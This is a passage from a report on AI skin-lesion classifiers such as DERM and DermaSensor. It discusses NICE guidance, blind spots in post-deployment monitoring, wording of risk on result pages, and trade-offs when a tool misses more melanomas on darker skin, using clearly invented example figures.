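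In March 2026, NICE specified that the missing evidence concerns Fitzpatrick types 5 and 6. This makes the research question clearer, but "black or brown skin" and "type 5 or 6" don't describe exactly the same people, so someone in the clinic has to decide whether the rule covers a patient before DERM gives its result. If staff leave the skin-tone field blank and the system treats a blank as light skin, the patient could go home without the review the rule was meant to guarantee. A blank field should therefore send the case to a clinician.

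In that update, NICE also said it no longer considers it essential for its next decision to compare DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists reading photographs. It describes the current evidence on this as good but indirect. It now wants data both from hospitals that use DERM autonomously and from those that keep the review. This is useful because the two kinds of hospital will learn different things about missed cancers.

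Patients have reasons to care whether a dermatologist will look at a benign result. In the evaluation that NICE cites, 21 people who had been offered DERM were interviewed. They were highly satisfied, mainly with the speed, but some considered a professional's review important. Lay members of NICE's committee worried that people with a benign result from AI alone might not trust it and would go back to their primary care physician. NHS England recommends that hospitals inform patients and get their consent first. Patients can't give meaningful consent without knowing whether a dermatologist will be involved if the result is benign.

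### Cancers that surveillance can't see

The largest published record of DERM in routine use covers two NHS hospitals from July 2021 to October 2022. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports a sensitivity for melanoma of at least 95% for both versions of the software used then. Several members of the research team worked for Skin Analytics. The hospitals saw 14,500 cases, but the accuracy figures are based on 8,571 lesions with confirmed outcomes, so at least 5,929 cases contributed no lesion to them.

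In a commentary that shares the study's main title, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) point out that the company modified the algorithm partway through. Each version's results are therefore based on fewer lesions than the total, and later versions need results of their own. In *Response*, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) defend routine monitoring because AI devices can perform worse in live use than in trials. This is a strong argument, but only if the monitoring can detect a decline.

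Monitoring often can't measure sensitivity, because that requires knowing about the cancers the tool missed. The tool described at the beginning of this report finds 57 of 60 cancers in 1,000 lesions. If the clinic follows up only the 339 positive results, it will learn of 57 cancers and no misses, and calculate a sensitivity of 100%. It would calculate the same figure for a much worse tool that found only 40 of the 60.

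Some missed cancers are found later, when the lesion grows and the patient returns. The number found depends on how long the clinic waits, whether the patient notices the change, and whether anyone connects the new diagnosis with the old result. If missed cancers are found less often in some groups of patients, monitoring can hide a difference between groups, as in this invented example.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
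|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 100 | 100 |
| Found by the tool | 90 | 70 |
| Missed, but known to the clinic later | 5 of 10 | 6 of 30 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 90 of 95 (95%) | 70 of 76 (92%) |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 70% |

In the example, the tool misses three times as many cancers on darker skin, but the monitoring report shows a gap of three percentage points. The example's assumption is plausible because skin cancer tends to be diagnosed later in people with dark skin.

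Adverse-event databases have the same weakness. The FDA would treat a false "Monitor" result from DermaSensor as an adverse event, but someone has to find the cancer, remember the scan and send in a form before there is a report. The FDA cited its databases as evidence about real-world risks in the 2026 order, but a small number of reports could have meant either that few cancers were missed or that few people were looking for missed cancers.

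Financial incentives can also bias the data. Skin Analytics reduces the price of an assessment with clinical review from £38.20 to £35.90 if the hospital shares later biopsy results. The discount is a sensible way to get outcome data, but biopsy results come mostly from lesions that someone found worrying.

The DermaSensor trial avoided all this by biopsying every lesion. A clinic can't do that to patients with harmless moles, but it can have dermatologists review a random sample of benign results. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 200 benign results is a cancer, they would have to check 598 of them without finding one. They should judge the photographs before they see the tool's label, since otherwise they may just agree with it. A hospital can also match its benign results against cancer registrations a year or two later, which would catch cancers that the reviewers missed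 and those diagnosed at other hospitals.

The NHS rule already requires a clinician to check every benign result for patients with black or brown skin, whereas under autonomous use nobody checks the benign results of light-skinned patients. If hospitals record what the clinician concluded and follow patients with black or brown skin over time, they will have better data on missed cancers in this group than in any other.

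## A specimen result page and limitations statement

DermaSensor's label contains the right facts, but its wording makes some of them easy to misread. Decades of research into how people read health risks can inform a better page for the invented skin-lesion classifier. In most of those studies, lay people answered questions about drug side effects or the chance of disease, so the findings are a better guide to the patient's page than to the physician's.

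### Numbers, words and intervals

Health communicators often advise writing frequencies instead of percentages. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *tips for using numbers* recommends "X in 100", and the American Academy of Family Physicians gives similar advice. For a single risk, the choice seems to matter little. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), a review of experiments, found strong evidence that percentages and "X in 100" cause equal concern. The same team's companion article, *Part 1*, found conflicting results on which format people remember better.

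Frequencies help readers who have to combine a base rate with a test's accuracy. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment with 160 gynaecologists in which the share of correct answers rose from 21% with probabilities to 87% with counts of people. The result page does this calculation for the physician, so frequencies lose most of that advantage here.

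Naming the group that a percentage describes matters more. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* criticises the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it leaves out whose chance it is. In the invented calibration test described earlier, among lesions with a score of 20%, 19 of 100 were malignant on lighter skin and 29 of 100 on darker skin. A page that prints only "20%" therefore understates the risk for people with darker skin.

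Writing the first risk as "1 in 5" would be a mistake. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that the "1 in X" format makes a risk seem larger, and moderate evidence that it makes people more inclined to act. The format might get more patients to their appointments, but it would exaggerate small risks. Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, report that people calculate better when the denominator stays the same. Following AAFP's advice to shorten "30 in 100" to "3 in 10" would make 19 of 100 and 29 of 100 harder to compare.

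Words convey probability much less reliably than numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that asked lay people what percentage a probability word stood for.

| Word | Average reading | Lowest and highest study averages |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7% and 21% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13% and 27% |
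| Possible | 43% | 37% and 62% |
| Likely | 72% | 66% and 94% |

Individual readers took "unlikely" to mean anything from 0% to 85%. The average reading fits the man's forearm spot quite well, but some patients would think the chance so low that they would see no reason to keep the appointment. *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models* (2024) proposes turning a model's confidence into words for fertility patients because numbers are hard to convey, but most patients seem to want numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, a majority preferred numbers, alone or with words. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who saw only words gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who saw words and numbers.

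A confidence interval has less predictable effects. Ancker and colleagues found no consistent effect on how large a risk seems, and weak evidence that people have more trouble answering questions about a range than about a single number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Average trust in the number was 4.52 when the text gave only an estimate and 4.31 when it added a range, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust fell to 3.51 when the text said instead that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

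In a second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, and people didn't see the number as any more or less certain. A physician may also miss that "21 to 39" is a much wider interval than "17 to 22", so the page has to explain the difference in words. These experiments used news-style statistics, and *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* found that reactions vary between countries.

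### The invented test behind the pages

All the figures in the specimens come from an invented test on 7,000 lesions, with the same overall sensitivity (95%) and specificity (70%) as the tool in the 1,000-lesion example. To keep the wording short, every cancer in the test is a melanoma.

| | Lighter skin | Brown or black skin |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Melanomas | 360 | 60 |
| Melanomas with a positive result | 354 (98%) | 45 (75%) |
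| Melanomas among negative results | 6 of 3,954 (0.2%) | 15 of 673 (2.2%) |

A negative result is about 15 times as likely to be a missed melanoma on brown or black skin as on lighter skin. Few real manufacturers have tested their tools on enough melanomas on dark skin to publish such a table.

In the invented clinic, patients with a positive result get an urgent appointment within two weeks. A dermatologist assesses everyone else's photographs within ten working days, or within two working days if the case has priority. The physician records an impression of the lesion before the result page opens.

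### A familiar image on lighter skin

The man of 58 with the dark spot on his forearm has a score of 20%, which is above the 10% threshold.

| Text on the physician's page | Reason |
|---|---|
| Book an urgent dermatology appointment. | A physician in a hurry may read only the first line. |
| Of 100 lesions on lighter skin with this score, about 19 were melanomas (95% confidence interval 17 to 22). | The page gives the rate that testers observed in similar patients instead of the raw score. |
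| We found no problem with the photograph, but this check misses some unusual lesions. | "Suitable image" would promise more than the detector can deliver. |
| A dermatologist will make the diagnosis. | The physician shouldn't tell the patient that the spot is, or isn't, cancer. |

The patient's version has the same content in a different form:

> You need an urgent appointment with a skin specialist. We will book it before you leave today. A computer program checked your photograph. Of 100 people with lighter skin and a result like yours, 19 had melanoma, a serious skin cancer, and 81 did not. The program can make mistakes. No skin specialist has looked at your photograph yet. If the spot grows, changes colour or bleeds before your appointment, call the clinic on the number below.

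The first and last lines tell him what to do, because people who learn the name of a condition often still choose the wrong next step. The second line gives both 19 and 81, because Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that a disease risk seems larger when people read the chance of having the disease than when they read the chance of not having it. The page omits the interval because it wouldn't change what he does.

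The sentence about mistakes is worth printing because some patients may not realise that the tool can be wrong. For *Patient Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Malignant Melanoma Diagnosis*, Lykke Lorentzen, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten Danish patients at high risk of melanoma, and one thought that a machine simply answers yes or no, without a physician's doubt. Ten interviews are too few to tell how common this belief is.

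A designer could add a picture of 100 small human figures, 19 of them coloured. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that adding such a picture to the number doesn't change how large a risk seems. Leaving out the other 81 figures would make the risk look larger.

### The same score on darker skin

A woman with dark brown skin has a spot on her calf, and the score is again 20%. Her physician reads:

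> Book an urgent dermatology appointment. Of the 100 lesions we have tested on brown or black skin with this score, 29 were melanomas. Because we have tested so few, the true figure could be from about 21 to 39 in 100. A dermatologist will make the diagnosis.

She gets the same appointment as the man, because both risks are well above the threshold. The second line corrects a score that is too low for her. The third explains why the interval is wide, which most readers wouldn't work out for themselves. The last line serves the same purpose as on the man's page.

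The page doesn't mention that the tool misses more melanomas on dark skin. That warning is vital when the score is low, but a physician with a positive result can't use it and might take it as a reason to doubt the result. If her score had been 4%, the page would have shown no number:

> The tool misses about 25 in every 100 melanomas on brown and black skin, so we do not show low scores. A dermatologist will assess these photographs within two working days. If you are worried now, book an urgent appointment.

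### A nail and a blurred photograph

A man has a dark streak under his thumbnail. The nurse selects "nail" as the body site, and the page stops the process before the classifier runs:

> We cannot give you a result because we have not tested this tool on nails. This does not mean that the nail is healthy. We have sent the photographs to a dermatologist, who will assess them within two working days. If the streak is new, getting wider or spreading onto the skin around the nail, book an urgent appointment now.

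The first line gives the cause, so nobody wastes time on a second photograph. The second guards against false reassurance, and the third tells the physician that the dermatologist's review has already started. The last line gives the physician something to look for while the patient is still in the room. The woman with the dark patch on her sole would have received this page with "soles" in place of "nails".

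A blurred photograph needs a different message, because the nurse can fix the problem:

> There is no result yet because the photograph is blurred. Take another before the patient leaves. Rest the lens on the skin and hold it still. If the second is also blurred, we will send both to a dermatologist.

The words "yet" and "before the patient leaves" make it harder to treat the case as finished. The lens instruction addresses a common cause of blur. Without the limit of two attempts, a busy nurse might give up after the fifth and leave nobody responsible for the lesion. The classifier doesn't score blurred photographs, so staff can't pick the more reassuring of two scores.

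### A low score and a worried physician

A man of 70 with light skin has a firm pink lump on his back that has doubled in size in six weeks. The tool gives it 2%. The physician has already recorded "suspicious", so the page reads:

> You marked this lesion as suspicious. Book an urgent appointment if you are still concerned. You do not need to give a reason. If you do not book an appointment, a dermatologist will assess the photographs within ten working days. Fewer than 1 in 100 lesions on lighter skin with a score below 10% was a melanoma. The tool often misses melanomas that have no brown or black colour. It detected 6 of 10.

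The first line puts the physician's judgment ahead of the score. Some physicians withdrew correct referrals after seeing DermaSensor's output, and requiring a written justification would probably make this more common. The second line states the low average risk. The third matters more for this patient, because the lump is pink and the average comes mostly from pigmented lesions. The page omits the label "low risk" because such labels may strengthen people's reactions to a number. The last line states that a specialist will review the lesion either way.

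Patients would probably support the physician. When Lykke Lorentzen and colleagues described a disagreement between a physician and an AI tool, their interviewees didn't side with either and wanted the lesion removed. Some appointments will be unneeded, but the physician knows how fast the lump has grown, which the classifier has no data on.

### The limitations statement

The statement has to work for someone who reads it once, perhaps months before using the tool:

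> This tool estimates the chance of melanoma from a dermoscopic photograph of a suspicious mole or spot. We tested version 3 on 7,000 lesions from adults at 12 clinics. It detected 354 of 360 melanomas on lighter skin (98%; 95% confidence interval 96% to 99%) and 45 of 60 on brown and black skin (75%; 63% to 84%). It detected only 6 of 10 melanomas that had no brown or black colour. About 30 of every 100 harmless lesions got a positive result. Do not use the tool on nails, palms, soles or people under 18, because we have not tested it on them. A low score does not rule out melanoma. A dermatologist assesses every lesion, within two working days if the patient has brown or black skin or the tool gives no result. If you are worried about a lesion, book an urgent appointment whatever the score.

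A cautious lawyer might instead prefer the sentence "This product may be less accurate for some users." From that, the reader can't tell which users are affected, how much less accurate the tool is for them, whether it misses cancers or raises false alarms, or what to do. The vague sentence is short, never goes out of date, and avoids the false precision of a percentage based on a handful of cases. But a maker with few cases can avoid this too by printing the counts, as in "6 of 10".

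A general warning could also lower trust among patients with light skin, for whom the tool works well, and still leave a physician unaware that the tool misses a quarter of melanomas on dark skin. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedged answers similarly made people less confident and less likely to accept an AI system's advice, without making their decisions more accurate.

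### What goes on the page and what goes in the manual

A fact belongs on the result page if it could change what the user does for this patient today. That covers the next step, the risk for similar patients, any known failure that applies to this lesion, and the date of the specialist review. A warning about nails should appear only when the nurse selects "nail", because staff soon stop reading a warning that appears on every page.

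The limitations statement should be one tap away. The manual can hold everything a hospital needs when it buys or checks the tool: where the training images came from, calibration in each group, the detector's false flags by skin tone, how the maker chose the threshold, and what changed between versions.

Templates exist for this longer document. The best known is the *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed in 2018. It describes a model's intended use, its training and test data, and its performance in different groups. The *model facts label*, proposed by Sendak and colleagues in 2020, is a one-page version for clinicians. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites that proposal as evidence that such labels improve trust calibration, but the 2020 article didn't test the label on users. Templates help makers remember what to disclose, but they don't ensure that a physician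 sees the relevant line at the right moment.

### When the tool serves one group worse

The maker of the invented tool knows that the tool misses 15 of 60 melanomas in patients with brown or black skin. The maker can warn users, lower the threshold for these patients, give every case priority review, or tell clinics not to use the tool for them. The table shows what each choice would do for 1,000 lesions in these patients.

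| Choice | Melanomas that get fast attention | Extra demand on dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 45, plus any that physicians refer despite a low score | Few extra appointments |
| Threshold of 7% | 50 | 45 more urgent appointments |
| Threshold of 1% | 57 | 370 more urgent appointments |
| Priority review of every low score | 45, plus those that dermatologists spot among the other 15 | 673 reviews within two days instead of ten |
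| No use of the tool | Those that dermatologists spot among all 60 | 1,000 priority reviews |

A warning is honest and takes little effort to add, and users have a right to the information whatever else the maker does. But a warning alone leaves physicians and patients to deal with the problem. The physician has to adjust a score mentally without knowing by how much, and the patient may have to argue for a second look. Patients who speak the clinic's language poorly, or who can't take another day off work, are the least able to do that. The maker could reduce the problem by collecting more images, but bears almost none of the burden.

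Lowering the threshold builds the correction into the tool, so nobody has to remember to apply it. Moving it from 10% to 7% finds 5 more melanomas but adds 40 false alarms. That is 8 false alarms for each extra melanoma found, within the 9 that the clinic already accepts. Lowering it to 1% would bring sensitivity close to the figure for lighter skin, but would add about 45 false alarms for each further melanoma found. No threshold can fix the underlying problem, which is that the model sorts lesions on dark skin poorly. Each false alarm also worries a patient and may lead to a biopsy scar, and all of these patients would belong to the group that the change is meant to help.

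Priority review is safer because it doesn't depend on the score. In the running example it also adds little work, since a dermatologist would assess those photographs within ten days anyway. In a service that discharges patients on the tool's result alone, each of the 673 would need an extra review. If dermatologists fall behind, either these patients or everyone else will wait longer. Dermatologists also miss more cancers on dark skin, so the review won't catch all 15.

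The case for restricting use is strongest where the maker has no evidence at all, as with nails and soles. Nobody should have to rely on a tool that may never have worked for people like them. Evidence does exist for brown and black skin, and a ban there would mean the tool no longer sends the 45 melanomas straight to an urgent appointment. It would also stop new images coming in from these patients, so later versions might be no better. A temporary restriction with a deadline for new data would reduce that harm, provided someone enforces the deadline.

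For this clinic, the best option seems to be priority review combined with the 7% threshold, the warning in the limitations statement, and a ban on using the tool on untested body sites. A restriction would be easier to justify if the tool detected only 20 of the 60 melanomas, because its positive results would then add little to the dermatologist's review.

All of these choices except the general warning require the system to know the patient's skin tone. Estimating it from the photograph is convenient but unreliable. Ethnicity records are a poor substitute because people of the same ethnicity vary widely in skin colour. The nurse could instead compare the patient's skin with printed swatches when taking the photograph, explain why the clinic records skin tone, and let the patient correct the match.

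Recording a patient's skin as too light is more dangerous than recording it as too dark. If staff recorded lighter skin for 100 of 1,000 patients with brown or black skin, those 100 would include about six melanomas, and the tool would miss one or two of them without triggering a priority review. If staff recorded darker skin for 900 of 9,000 patients with lighter skin, no patient would lose a review, but dermatologists would have about 590 more photographs to assess within two days. The rule "If unsure, choose the darker swatch" is therefore safe, but a clinic has to plan for the extra reviews.

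### Testing the page before release

Testers should first check whether people understand the page by showing it to patients and clinicians who haven't seen it before and asking about the points that would be dangerous to misunderstand.

| Question | Right answer | Dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has a skin specialist looked at your photograph? | Not yet | Yes |
| What does "No result" tell you about the nail? | Nothing | It is healthy |
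| What will you do if the spot grows before your appointment? | Call the clinic | Wait for the appointment |
| Does a score below 10% rule out melanoma? | No | Yes |

Thirty people, the number in DermaSensor's simulated-use test, are enough to find bad sentences but not to prove that a page is safe. Even if all 30 answer a question correctly, up to about 10% of users could still get it wrong. The group should include older people and people who dislike numbers. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a skin cancer screening experiment in which age and familiarity with statistics affected the quality of people's decisions when they worked with AI.

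The next step is a reader study in which the tool is sometimes wrong. The researchers could randomly assign physicians to the specimen page or to a plain one that prints "Melanoma: 20%", with the same cases and buttons on both. The errors should be ones the tool really makes, because inventing them at random would produce mistakes that no physician will meet in the clinic. Xu and colleagues used real errors in their study of lay people by drawing photographs from a pool of 82 and leaving the classifier's answers unchanged.

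The cases also need to cover each combination of result and warning. Wang and colleagues left out correct predictions with high uncertainty, which are needed to test whether a warning makes people reject good advice. For the skin tool, the set should include melanomas with low scores, harmless moles with high scores, nails, blurred photographs and some familiar lesions that the detector flagged by mistake.

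The main outcome should be the share of melanomas missed by the tool that physicians refer anyway. Suppose they refer 50% of these with the plain page and 65% with the specimen page. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 170 judgments per page, or 43 physicians per page if each sees four such melanomas. They should recruit more, because one physician's four judgments tend to be similar. The study should also count unneeded referrals, since a page that led physicians to refer everyone would score perfectly on the main outcome.

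The researchers need those numbers separately for melanomas on lighter skin and on brown or black skin, which doubles the number of cases required. They should also ask patients with brown or black skin whether the page would put them off using the service. The maker should decide before the study which results would stop the release. If physicians' referrals of missed melanomas rose from 80 to 90 of 100 on lighter skin but fell from 65 to 60 of 100 on darker skin, the average would rise from 72.5% to 75%, but the maker should still revise the page before release.
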